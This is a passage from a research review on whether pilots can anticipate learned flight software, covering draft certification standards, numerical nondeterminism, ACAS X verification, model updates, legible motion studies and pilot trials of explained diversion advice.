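EASA's 2021 draft treated stability and robustness together. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat matched that draft with work at NASA. As part of that work, his team built a series of test sets, each less like the training images than the last, to find the point at which a model's performance fell off. They had learned to be careful with ordinary test sets, because images taken moments apart in the same video are so alike that splitting them between training and testing makes a network look more accurate than it is.

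A frozen model can also become less accurate as its operating environment comes to differ from its training data. EASA calls this *model drift*. For example, if airports adopted a new style of runway lighting, a camera system could fail on approaches it used to handle.

Industry is writing a standard on the same assumption. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft limited to non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, meaning on labelled examples. The draft applies only up to assurance level C, which excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic (level A) or hazardous (level B). EASA initially sets the same ceiling for supervised learning in aircraft. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August to mid-September that year. The joint committee then planned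 a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but warned that the schedule could change.

The draft standard leaves a large gap for learned software that flies an aircraft. Developers often train such software by reinforcement learning, which the committee has deferred to a second issue of the standard, and an error in the software could well be catastrophic. Human factors are also outside the draft's scope, so a developer could follow the standard fully without checking whether a pilot can anticipate what the model will do.

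### How a frozen model can still vary

Computers store most of a network's numbers with limited precision. Single precision keeps about seven decimal digits, and the numbers it can represent near 100,000,000 are eight apart. The order of addition therefore matters:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −99,999,999, but it rounds back to −100,000,000.

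A network adds up thousands of products in each layer. Parallel hardware divides this work among many small processors, and some programs add the partial sums in whatever order they arrive. The total can then differ in its last digits from one run to the next. In a controller that sets an elevator angle, the difference is usually far too small to matter. But if a network scores "turn left" and "turn right" almost equally, the difference can change which one it chooses.

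*Hidden state* causes another kind of variation. A controller might average the wind over the past 20 seconds to avoid reacting to every gust. Two aircraft at the same height and speed, in the same wind, could then get different elevator commands because one flew through a gust 15 seconds earlier. The controller is still deterministic, because the definition includes the internal state, but to a pilot who can't see that state, the same situation seems to have produced two different responses.

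Language models, which some cockpit products use to interpret radio calls, add deliberate randomness. The model gives each possible next word, or part of a word, a score *z*, and software draws one with probability proportional to

exp(*z*/*T*),

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. If there are two candidates and one scores one point higher, the software picks it 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5. At a temperature of zero it always takes the highest score, but the answers can still vary. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent a language model the same question 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different answers. The server had processed the question alongside varying numbers of other requests, which changed the order of the additions. When they made the order independent of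 the other requests, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

Another remedy is whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition makes no difference unless a total gets too large to store. Engineers can also require the same processor and software version in every aircraft, and record the internal state with the inputs. For a language model, they can start the random number generator from the same seed each time.

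Determinism may do little for a pilot. A random number generator with a fixed seed produces the same sequence every time, yet nobody watching can guess the next number. Sensor readings in flight also almost never repeat exactly, so a pilot almost never sees identical inputs give identical outputs. Determinism mainly helps engineers, who need repeatable tests, and accident investigators, who may want to replay what happened.

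### Putting a number on stability

A function *f* has a *Lipschitz bound* *L* if, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′,

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L* ‖*x* − *x*′‖.

*L* limits how much the function can magnify a difference between inputs. In many networks, each unit passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero, which can't increase a difference. For these networks, engineers can get an upper bound on *L* by multiplying together the largest magnification in each layer.

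Suppose a controller has three layers that magnify differences by at most 4, 3 and 2. One unit of input stands for 1,000 feet of height error, and one unit of output for one degree of elevator. Then *L* is at most 4 × 3 × 2 = 24, or 0.024 degrees per foot, so a 20-foot altimeter error can change the elevator by at most 0.48 degrees. The real maximum may be much smaller, because the difference that one layer magnifies most is seldom the one that the next layer magnifies most. In a large network, the product of these limits can be so high that the bound is useless.

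A draft standard from ISO/IEC, two international standards bodies, uses a stricter definition of stability, which requires the output to stay the same when specified disturbances alter the input. This suits a network that labels images, since a little blur shouldn't change the label from "aircraft" to "cloud". The definition is less suitable for a controller, which should move the elevator slightly when the height changes slightly.

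Even a good bound on the controller doesn't limit how far the aircraft's path can vary, because each output affects the next input. Suppose the controller and aircraft together can magnify a difference by 2% per step, with ten steps per second. After 30 seconds, a difference of one foot could have grown to about 380 feet. If they instead shrink it by 2% per step, it almost disappears. Pilots predict where the aircraft will go, so they benefit from stability in the whole loop rather than in the network alone.

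A system that chooses between separate options can't be stable for every input. A collision-avoidance system might score "climb" and "descend" so that both scores change smoothly with the other aircraft's height. At some height the scores cross, and a difference of one foot reverses the advice. Designers can add a penalty for changing advice already given, which stops the system from switching back and forth. But the advice then depends on the previous advice, which is another hidden state unless the display shows it.

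### Can pilots anticipate ACAS X?

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems meant to succeed TCAS, the one that airliners have carried for decades. It makes a useful test case because its logic is fixed but nobody wrote it as a set of rules. According to the FAA, it replaces TCAS's scenario-based design with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. More precisely, engineers supply a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may move and a list of penalties, very large for a near-collision and small for disturbing a crew unnecessarily. A computer then works out the expected cost *C* of giving each advisory *a* in each situation *s*:

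*C*(*s*, *a*) = penalty(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) min *C*(*s*′, *a*′).

The sum covers each situation *s*′ that might come next, weighted by its probability, and assumes that the system will then give the advisory *a*′ with the lowest cost. This calculation is done before the system enters service. In flight, the software looks up the costs in a table about once a second and picks the advisory with the lowest cost.

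An instructor can explain much of TCAS by saying that it warns crews when the estimated time to closest approach falls below a threshold. ACAS X has no equally short rule, because the point at which an advisory becomes worthwhile varies across its lookup table. The software also accounts for uncertainty about the other aircraft's position and speed, and the pilot's display does not show all of that uncertainty.

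A traffic advisory, spoken as "Traffic, traffic", usually comes before a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Crews therefore know that an instruction may follow, but often can't anticipate which one. Standard procedures don't require them to. Pilots are taught not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and to start following a resolution advisory within about five seconds. The instructions are short and few, and crews practise the response in simulators.

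ACAS X works around the pilot's inability to predict it by giving a simple command to follow. This suits rare emergencies, but a pilot supervising an autopilot for hours has no such command. Pilots' expectations still matter, however. A crew that has begun to climb relies on the system not to reverse its advice without good reason, and the designers of ACAS X included penalties for reversals.

Compliance figures can't measure how well pilots anticipate advisories, because a pilot may obey one they didn't expect. Researchers could stop a simulator at "Traffic, traffic" and ask pilots which resolution advisory, if any, will follow. Pilots with years of TCAS experience would be interesting to test, since they might expect ACAS X to issue advisories at the same moments as TCAS.

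### What researchers have proved about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft, and it can advise turns. Its early table needed more than two gigabytes, too much for some avionics, so researchers trained 45 small networks, totaling about three megabytes, to imitate it. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five options: no advisory, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

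EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) groups methods for testing a network's robustness into empirical, statistical and formal ones. Formal methods can cover every input in a region instead of a sample. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for the ACAS Xu networks in *Reluplex*. Each network has 300 units that are either on or off, and once the pattern of on and off units is known, the rest is linear arithmetic. There are 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, too many to check one at a time, but their program could rule out most of them in large groups.

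They proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is 250 to 400 feet away on the left and approaching on an almost exactly opposite heading. They also tested whether a network that had advised a weak left turn would either continue or cancel that advice when there was large vertical separation, and the program found a case in which it did neither. Around some chosen inputs they proved that no disturbance up to a certain size would change the advisory, and around others they found one that did.

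Proofs like these could help instructors, because a proven rule has no exceptions within its region. Brat describes a NASA tool called Prophecy that infers a region of inputs in which a network probably behaves in a certain way, then tries to prove that it always does. But a pilot can only use a rule if its conditions are easy to recognise, and "250 to 400 feet away on an opposite heading" covers very few encounters.

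Rules about single outputs also don't show that a whole encounter will end safely. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) followed the networks' advice from step to step. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed at once and an intruder that flew straight, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can make a proof based on exact arithmetic fail on a real computer. They built inputs that changed the output of image networks that had passed a verifier's robustness check.

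### When the fleet gets an update

Developers will sometimes replace a frozen model, and pilots' experience will be with the old one. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2019), participants judged whether objects on an imaginary production line were defective, either by accepting an AI's recommendation or by working out the answer themselves. They gradually learned when the AI was wrong. Partway through, the researchers switched to a more accurate AI that made mistakes where the old one had not, and the combined performance of person and AI fell.

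Bansal and colleagues measure *compatibility* as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. The hypothetical landing system described earlier fails in 200 of 10,000 landings, all in low sun, when pilots know to take over. An update halves the failures to 100, of which 20 are in low sun and 80 on wet runways. Pilots who still take over only in low sun avoid the 20 failures there but are unprepared for the 80 on wet runways. The new version gets right 9,720 of the 9,800 landings that the old one got right, so its compatibility is 99.2%. An engineer might be pleased with that figure, although unexpected failures have risen from none to 80.

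Developers can train for compatibility by minimising

(error of new model) + *λ* × (its error on cases the old model got right).

A larger *λ* preserves more of what pilots have learned but may reduce accuracy. Developers can also count failures in the situations where pilots rely on the system, and tell crews about any new weakness before they fly with the update. If an airline updates its aircraft one at a time, a pilot may fly the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon. Showing the version number helps little unless the pilot remembers what changed.

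The FAA requires developers to assure the safety of every new version, which would catch an update that made the landing system worse overall. It might not catch this one, which improved the system but left the pilots' knowledge of it out of date. The production-line participants had to discover the new errors on their own, whereas airlines can retrain pilots. The experiment therefore shows what an unexplained update can do, but it is weaker evidence about one that comes with good training.

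### Networks that adapted in flight

NASA has tried both approaches on the same modified F-15. In 1999 it flew the aircraft with networks that engineers had trained beforehand and whose weights stayed fixed in flight. Later flights used a network that kept adjusting its weights, in an attempt to keep the aircraft controllable after damage or a failure. In outline, the change to each weight was

Δ*w* = −*γeφ*(*x*),

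where *e* is the difference between how the aircraft responded and how a healthy aircraft should have, *φ*(*x*) is the input to that weight, and *γ* sets the speed of adaptation.

Contrary to the usual argument for freezing, changing a controller's weights can make the aircraft more predictable to the pilot. If part of the tail jams, a frozen controller keeps the same weights, but the aircraft no longer responds as the pilot expects. An adaptive controller changes its weights to keep the response familiar. If this works, the pilot can keep using what they already know about the aircraft.

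Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) reported mixed results in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft while the system simulated a jammed tail surface, with and without adaptation. The adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch. In roll, however, the pilots tended to get into *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which their corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's movements and worsen the swings. To avoid this, pilots need to anticipate how the aircraft will respond, and the adaptation did not reliably make that possible.

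These were test pilots who knew the system would simulate a failure. An airline crew would have to work out whether the network had adapted yet. A correction that suited the aircraft before the network adapted might be too strong a few seconds later.

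## Can an aircraft's movement show what it is about to do?

Crews often discover a misunderstanding only when the aircraft moves, so designers could try to shape its movement to show sooner what it will do. Researchers have tested this idea mainly with robot arms and small drones. In their experiments with people, the machines followed hand-written planning methods or recorded movements, not trained networks.

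### Predictable motion and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often treat as one. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early from the motion. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand but write more carefully when someone else has to read it.

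This is a narrower kind of predictability than an operator needs, because it assumes the operator already knows the goal. It can also conflict with legibility. Suppose a robot reaches for the left of two cups standing close together. People expect a straight reach, but for the first half of the movement the robot could equally be reaching for the right cup. If the hand swings out to the left first, people can tell the goal sooner, but the path is not the one they expected.

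### How an observer infers the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa assumed that people expect efficient movement. Each path has a cost *C*, such as its length, and costlier paths are exponentially less likely. With a rationality factor *β*, which sets how strongly the observer expects efficiency, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*G* | path so far) ∝ *P*(*G*) exp{−*β*[*C*(path so far) + *V*(*Q*, *G*) − *V*(*S*, *G*)]},

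where *S* is the start, *Q* is the present position, *V* is the lowest possible cost of getting from a point to goal *G*, and *P*(*G*) is how likely the observer thought that goal was beforehand. The square brackets contain the detour, meaning the extra cost of reaching *G* by way of the path so far. The observer favours the goal that makes the path look least like a detour.

For example, a vehicle starts at (0, 0) and could be heading for a left goal at (−1, 4) or a right goal at (1, 4). Cost is path length, *β* is 5, and the observer initially thinks both goals are equally likely. The vehicle is heading for the left goal, either straight or along a bowed path through (−0.75, 1).

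| Path and position | Detour if going left | Detour if going right | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, at (−0.25, 1) | 0 | 0.16 | 69% |
| Bowed, at (−0.75, 1) | 0.14 | 0.60 | 91% |

The bowed path is only 3% longer than the straight one, but an observer who knew the goal would consider it about half as likely, so the vehicle has become less predictable as well as more legible.

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal *G*\* over the whole movement, which lasts for a time *T*:

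legibility = ∫ *P*(*G*\* | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The weight *f*(*t*) can be *T* − *t*, so that early moments count most. A rough version uses the probabilities at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up, weighted 3, 2 and 1. The straight path then scores 0.81 and the bowed path almost 0.95.

These figures depend on *β*, which researchers have to estimate from real observers. If *β* is 1, the probabilities in the table fall to 54% and 61%. The model also has no limit on exaggeration. A path through (−2, 1) is 31% longer than the straight one, and the formula gives the left goal more than 99% at that point, but a real observer might decide that the vehicle was going somewhere else.

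### Experiments with people

Dragan and Srinivasa showed videos to 432 people recruited online. In each video, a simulated point, a two-armed robot or a person reached for one of two nearby objects, along either the more predictable or the more legible path. Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and rated how well the video matched it on a scale of 1 to 7. The predictable path scored 0.8 points higher on average. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earned more points for being right early. They averaged 6.75 points on the legible path and 5.73 on the predictable one, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were statistically significant, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

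The predictable path did not do better for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was too big to pass the other object safely, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. Observers can't agree on the efficient path if they disagree about what the machine can do. Pilots probably agree more about a familiar airliner, but they may disagree just as much about a new type of uncrewed aircraft.

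A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, tested how far to exaggerate the movement. Participants saw the point follow either the most predictable path or one of six increasingly exaggerated ones, each with twice the permitted cost of the last. Scores rose up to the third exaggerated path and then levelled off. The researchers had expected them to fall, so they showed the first half of three of the paths to another 90 people. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident and less accurate than those who saw the moderate one, and more of them believed the point was heading for neither goal. The researchers propose capping the path's cost, but the right cap may differ between situations.

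Their experiments with people used only two possible goals. For more crowded scenes, they computed paths but did not test them on observers. In these computed results, when three goals are in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because curving to either side would suggest one of the other goals. An aircraft landing on the middle of three parallel runways would therefore have no useful way to exaggerate its path. When there is an obstacle, the legible path can pass closer to it than people would expect, but no aircraft should fly closer to a hill to make its destination clearer.

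### Working alongside a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues) tested whether legible motion helps people work with a robot. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with predictable motion, legible motion and "functional" motion, which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything.

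When the cups were close together, participants identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. When the cups were far apart, the type of motion made no difference. Legible motion did not significantly shorten the whole task, partly because some participants who had guessed early looked back at the robot to make sure. Operators who have to verify an early guess may lose much of the time they gained by making it.

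Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as the more predictable of the two, although it was less direct. In an online follow-up, 16 people watched the same kinds of motion without having to guess the goal, and about 70% of the time they chose the predictable motion as closer to what they expected. People seem to call motion predictable when it makes their task easier, which is another reason to test pilots' predictions instead of relying on their ratings.

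The functional motion came from a planner that searches for a path partly at random, and the researchers picked its least legible paths. Some participants saw a purpose in the detours, thinking that the robot was searching for a cup or had tricked them. Pilots could make the same mistake with a trained flight-control system, for instance by reading an intention into an early level-off.

### Training a robot to be legible

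Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, trained a network to produce robot motion at any setting from −1 (ambiguous) to 1 (legible). The network is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random numbers and removes the noise in steps until a usable path remains. To train it, they generated a varied set of curved paths and ranked them by a legibility score, and the network learned to produce a path of the requested rank. In simulated reaches for one of two blocks, it matched an earlier method designed only for maximum legibility, and it always reached the block.

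They labelled the middle setting, 0, predictable. But an observer wouldn't necessarily expect a path that ranks halfway between ambiguous and legible, so the setting may not give a pilot a predictable path.

*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) adds small networks to a frozen, trained diffusion model to steer it towards either legible or efficient paths. The system chooses between them by checking whether another goal lies inside an ellipse around the robot's route. In a simulated navigation task with ambiguous goals, the score for keeping away from the wrong goal rose from 0.42 to 0.64, while efficiency fell from 0.77 to 0.47. When the goal was clear, efficiency rose from 0.61 to 0.85. The system also ran on a real robot arm, where it took about five seconds to compute each movement.

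Neither team tested its system on human observers. Their scores depend on where the path lies relative to the wrong goal, and the experiment with 297 responses suggests that people stop benefiting from extra exaggeration well before such a score stops rising. Switching styles also creates a problem for anyone supervising the system, because the two styles are in effect modes and the observer can't see the ellipse that determines when the system changes between them. A crew might watch an aircraft fly straight to a waypoint one day and curve towards it the next because another possible destination was nearby.

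### What people can read from a drone's flight

Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2014), in *Communication of Intent in Assistive Free Flyers*, borrowed three techniques from film animation. Their drones flew in arcs, sped up and slowed down gradually ("easing"), or moved backwards before going forwards ("anticipation"). In the first of two studies, 85 people watched videos of a virtual drone in a warehouse, paused each one when they thought they knew where the drone was going, and chose from four answers.

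None of the techniques made people significantly more accurate for any single manoeuvre. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, arcs with easing did better than ordinary flight when the drone was avoiding a person, and easing raised the score overall. Anticipation lowered it, probably because the backward movement delayed the informative part of the flight. An aeroplane can't fly backwards, and a short turn to the right before a turn to the left would mislead others nearby.

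In the second study, 24 people sat in a room with a real drone while an experimenter triggered its programmed movements. They preferred the drone that used the animation techniques, found its motion more natural and felt safer near it. These ratings do not show that people could better predict where the drone would go next.

*Aerial Flight Paths for Communication* (Bevins and Duncan, 2021) reports a series of studies on what drone movements mean to untrained people. In the first, 64 people watched videos of eight repeated movements and chose a label for each. Half chose from two labels and the other half from seven. A spiral was the clearest signal. It meant landing to 87.5% of the people with two labels and 59% of those with seven. A figure of eight was much less reliable. In the two-label group, 84% thought it meant the drone had lost a sensor, but the most popular answer in the seven-label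 group was "change position", with 41%. From the whole series, Bevins and Duncan concluded that people interpret simple movements most consistently, and they recommended a plain descent as the signal for landing.

A descent suggests that an aircraft is about to land because it is the first part of landing, but observers have to learn what a figure of eight means, as they do with lights. Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2015), in *Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots*, fitted drones with visual signals of their direction. Observers were significantly faster and more accurate with three of the designs than with no signal. This is stronger evidence than they had previously found for changing the flight path, and a signal doesn't lengthen the flight.

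### What changes in an aircraft

The crew usually knows the goal because they have entered the route, selected the altitude or accepted the clearance. They need motion that matches their expectations. A curved path that helps an outside observer infer the goal could look like an error to the crew, and they might take over. Designers therefore can't choose one path that is both as clear as possible to outside observers and as predictable as possible to the pilots.

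Even so, a crew that knows the selected altitude may not know whether the automation will stop there. In the earlier example of a climb to 5,000 feet, the pilot had 12 seconds' warning if the conventional autopilot failed to level off. Suppose designers use a single written rule to make the learned controller slow the climb from 1,500 to 1,200 feet per minute at 4,000 feet. A pilot who sees no change there has 40 seconds' warning, and the slower climb adds only about seven seconds to a normal flight.

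A message on the annunciator could give the same information, but pilots seldom look there. A change in the climb appears on the instruments they already watch. The change would have to be large enough to notice in turbulence, which hid a slow climb from the DC-9 crew.

Pilots can't use movement to distinguish two states that produce the same movement. On Asiana 214, the thrust levers were at idle with the autothrottle in HOLD, but a working autothrottle could also have left them there while the aircraft was faster than its target speed of 137 knots. Until the speed fell below that target, the levers' position didn't show that HOLD was active.

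Other pilots and controllers are more like the observers in the robot experiments, because they may not know where an aircraft is going. But they often see its movement late and in little detail. If one unit in the worked example is a nautical mile, the two goals are two miles apart and about four miles ahead. An aircraft flying the bowed path at 250 knots reaches the informative point after 18 seconds. If a controller's display updates every five seconds, it has shown three or four new positions by then. The aircraft must then turn back about 32 degrees to reach its goal, and the controller may mistake the first sign of that turn for a change of plan.

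The bow also puts the aircraft half a mile to the side of the straight path. A controller who has cleared the aircraft along that path will treat the bow as a deviation, and may have put other traffic where it leads. Designers must also account for the extra fuel and passenger discomfort from turns that navigation doesn't require. Flying 3% farther is trivial for one short manoeuvre, but an airline would not accept it over the whole of every flight.

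Aviation already has ways to make goals clear without requiring aircraft to fly extra distance. Around many small airports, pilots fly a standard rectangular circuit, so an observer who sees an aircraft on one side of the rectangle knows which turn comes next. Radio calls and published routes also provide the mutual predictability that Klein and colleagues wanted in a team. In the formula, this knowledge changes *P*(*G*). If the observer is already 90% sure that the aircraft will go left, the straight path raises this to 95% at the first checkpoint, which is higher than the bowed path achieved without prior knowledge.

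Shared expectations mislead an observer when an aircraft departs from them. Suppose the observer is 90% sure that the aircraft will go left, but it goes right. At the matching point, the observer gives the right-hand goal a probability of only 20% if the path is straight, compared with 53% if it is bowed. Exaggeration is therefore most useful when an aircraft does something the procedures did not lead people to expect and nobody has had a chance to say so by radio.

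### Where legible motion could still help

Small uncrewed aircraft near people on the ground are the best candidates for using movement to show what they will do next. A bystander can see the drone but doesn't know its goal and has no radio, and a slow drone can often take a wider path safely. Drones that inspect buildings or deliver parcels could begin an obvious descent early to show where they will land, or curve visibly around a person.

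Movement could also show intent when a pilot encounters an uncrewed aircraft. If the uncrewed aircraft's learned avoidance system makes one early, definite turn, the pilot can see which side it will pass on, whereas a series of small corrections may leave this unclear until the aircraft are close. Under the international collision rules, ships are already expected to change course by enough for another vessel to notice. An aircraft's turn must still follow the right-of-way rules and any coordinated avoidance instructions, so a designer could choose its timing and size more freely than its direction.

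A simulator trial could test both encounters and the slower climb. For encounters, one group of pilots would supervise the learned aircraft, a second would fly nearby and see it through the windscreen, and a group of controllers would watch it on a display with a realistic delay. The aircraft would fly its most efficient path, a legible path with a fixed limit on extra distance, or the efficient path with a radio call or light signal. Researchers would ask all three groups to predict what the aircraft would do, as in the forward simulation test described earlier. They would also count unnecessary takeovers and losses of separation, and measure the distance added. For the slower climb, they would deliberately make the aircraft fail to level off and compare how quickly pilots noticed with and without the slower climb.

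Some flights should include gusts that push the aircraft sideways, because an observer who has learned to read a bow in the flight path as a signal may mistake a gust's effect for one. The comparison with radio calls and lights matters most. If the legible path works better than ordinary flight but no better than a radio call, designers should use it only where nobody can hear the call.

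## Do explanations help pilots in the time they have?

Pilots can learn things from a message on a display that they can't learn from the aircraft's movement, such as why the automation ranked one airport above another. But they can use the message only if they have time to read and judge it as well as to notice the problem and act. For example, if a pilot has 20 seconds and needs three to notice a warning and seven to carry out the response, ten are left for the explanation.

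An explanation may not improve pilots' decisions even when they have time for it. Researchers have studied this mainly with advice on where to divert, a decision pilots usually have minutes to make. The advice mostly came from hand-written programs, so these studies show how pilots use explanations but provide little evidence about explaining a trained network.

### What an explanation is worth

Suppose a system explains every piece of advice it gives. Compared with the same advice unexplained, the average value of an explanation is

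*V* = *e* Δ*h* *C* − (1 − *e*) Δ*r* *c* − *D*.

Here *e* is the share of advice that is wrong, Δ*h* is the rise in the share of wrong advice that pilots catch, and *C* is the loss from following wrong advice. Δ*r* is the rise in the share of good advice that pilots reject, *c* is the loss from rejecting it, and *D* is the average loss from the delay.

In an invented example, 2% of the advice is wrong, and following wrong advice does 100 units of harm. If explanations help pilots catch 30 percentage points more of the errors, they prevent 0.02 × 0.30 × 100 = 0.60 units of harm per piece of advice. If pilots also reject 3 percentage points more of the good advice, and each rejection does 10 units of harm, that adds back 0.98 × 0.03 × 10 = 0.29 units. The explanations then help overall only if the delay they cause does less than 0.31 units of harm per piece of advice.

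When a route change is half an hour away, spending ten seconds reading does almost no harm, so the explanation keeps nearly all of its value. In an emergency, a delay can do as much harm as an error. If reading made pilots respond too late in four cases out of 1,000, with a loss of 100 each time, the average loss would be 0.40 per case and the explanation would do more harm than good.

Even an explanation that takes no time can do harm if it persuades pilots whether or not the advice is right. Suppose it makes them 30 points less likely to catch an error and 3 points less likely to reject good advice. Both signs in the example then reverse, and each use of the explanation causes a net loss of 0.31 units.

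This matters for reading the experiments, because many of them measure how often pilots agree with the advice. If *r* is the share of good advice they reject and *h* the share of wrong advice they catch, they agree with a share

*A* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*) + *e*(1 − *h*).

When pilots agree with the automation more often, it can mean that they are rejecting good advice less often or that they are missing more errors. Higher trust ratings are ambiguous in the same way. To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to include some wrong advice and count how often pilots notice it.

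### NASA's emergency landing planner

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner searches for routes to nearby runways and estimates the risk of each one from the weather, the approach and the runway. In an early simulator test, pilots with the planner generally made quicker and better decisions in very bad weather. But the display did not make the risk obvious. Many pilots preferred a long runway even when a shorter one had better weather and wind, and those who chose a worse option for its longer runway tended to crash.

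In *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) tested whether showing pilots the risk and the reasons for it would help. Twelve commercial pilots worked through six diversions on a set of linked slides, with no time limit. For two diversions, they saw only basic information, such as the weather and runway length. For another two, they also saw the planner's estimate of their chance of landing at the first attempt. For the other two, they could also read the reasons, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing.

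Pilots trusted the planner significantly more when they saw its reasons than when they saw the basic information. All 12 preferred having the reasons, and one said "it helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed". The displays made no significant difference to the pilots' workload or their confidence in their own choices.

In half of the scenarios, the pilots knew a relevant fact that the planner did not use, such as a passenger's medical emergency, so the planner's safest option was not necessarily the best one. The pilots ranked the possible diversions, and Ho and colleagues correlated the pilots' rankings with the planner's. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

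| | Basic information | With the risk estimate | With the estimate and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner used all the relevant facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Planner left out a relevant fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

When the planner used all the facts, the estimate seemed to bring pilots closer to the planner's ranking, and the reasons added nothing. The reasons seemed to matter only when pilots had grounds to disagree with the planner, and then they moved pilots towards its ranking. Ho and colleagues suggested that the reasons may have been too convincing and made pilots trust the planner too much.

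However, the display had no statistically significant effect in either row, and each figure in the second row comes from only about a dozen rankings. The researchers also measured how well each pilot's ranking correlated with one pooled from all the pilots. In the scenarios with a missing fact, the correlation fell from 0.72 with basic information to 0.48 with the reasons. This fits the idea that the reasons drew pilots away from their usual judgement, but the change was not significant either. The result is best treated as a sign of a possible risk, which later experiments would need to check.

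### Six aircraft at once

NASA built the planner into a ground station for a future in which airliners fly with smaller crews and someone on the ground helps in emergencies. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 commercial pilots to act as the person on the ground. In each of six scenarios, the pilot had to find diversions for six aircraft. The researchers put the pilots under time pressure but did not state a limit in seconds.

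The pilots again saw a recommendation alone, a recommendation with the chance of landing at the first attempt, or a recommendation with both that chance and reasons. In each scenario, three aircraft had a good option, with a chance of at least 80%. For the other three, the best option had a 40% to 65% chance.

Trust again rose with each addition to the display, but the pilots' behavior is more informative. With a bare recommendation, they checked the weather report or approach chart behind it about 63% of the time. With the estimate, with or without reasons, they did so 28% to 44% of the time. For aircraft with a good option, they looked at other airports in 74% of cases with the bare recommendation, 38% with the estimate, and 37% with the estimate and reasons. For aircraft with only risky options, they did so in 73% to 78% of cases across all three displays.

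The estimated chance of landing changed how pilots spent their time, but the reasons had little effect. In Chen's scheme, the estimate is a forecast, which is one level above the reasons. It showed the pilots which aircraft needed more of their attention, and someone with six aircraft and little time needs to know that most. The reasons also did not reliably teach the pilots how the planner worked. In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested that the planner choose airports by a different method, which was in effect the one it already used.

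Whether less checking is good depends on how often the estimate is wrong, which this experiment could not show. Each recommendation was the best option by the planner's own risk calculation, so pilots lost nothing by skipping the checks. Suppose that 2% of the recommendations were wrong, and that pilots found 80% of the errors when they checked and none when they did not. If they checked 31% of the recommendations instead of 63%, they would catch about 25% of the errors instead of 50%. Counting each missed error as a loss of 100 units, as before, the added loss would be about 0.50 units per recommendation. The time saved might be worth more than that to someone handling six emergencies, but a designer would have to measure both.

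Sadler and colleagues wrote in their abstract that pilots agreed more with the planner when it was more transparent, but in their analysis they found no statistically significant effect of transparency on agreement. They did find a significant effect on trust, as researchers had in several earlier experiments, including work by Mercado and colleagues on people supervising several uncrewed vehicles. Mercado and colleagues also reported that more transparency improved decisions without adding workload, which is more encouraging than the results of the pilot studies. They first added the reasoning behind a plan, then its projected outcome and uncertainty, so their design could separate the effects of these two kinds of information.

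### A plausible airport with a hidden problem

*Beyond Recommendations*, a study of diversion support, did include bad advice. Its 32 pilots worked in four groups of eight, and all of them had a table of nearby airports. The first group had only the table. The second also got recommendations, with yellow and red highlights marking the criteria that an airport barely met or failed. The third got no recommendations but saw similar highlights continuously, starting before the emergency. The fourth saw the continuous highlights and also got recommendations once something went wrong. The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula with so many criteria that pilots would have found it almost as hard to follow as a neural network.

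In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before the flight was due to land there. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but many other aircraft would be diverting there too, and the formula did not include traffic. One of the eight pilots who had only the table chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with six of those who had recommendations.

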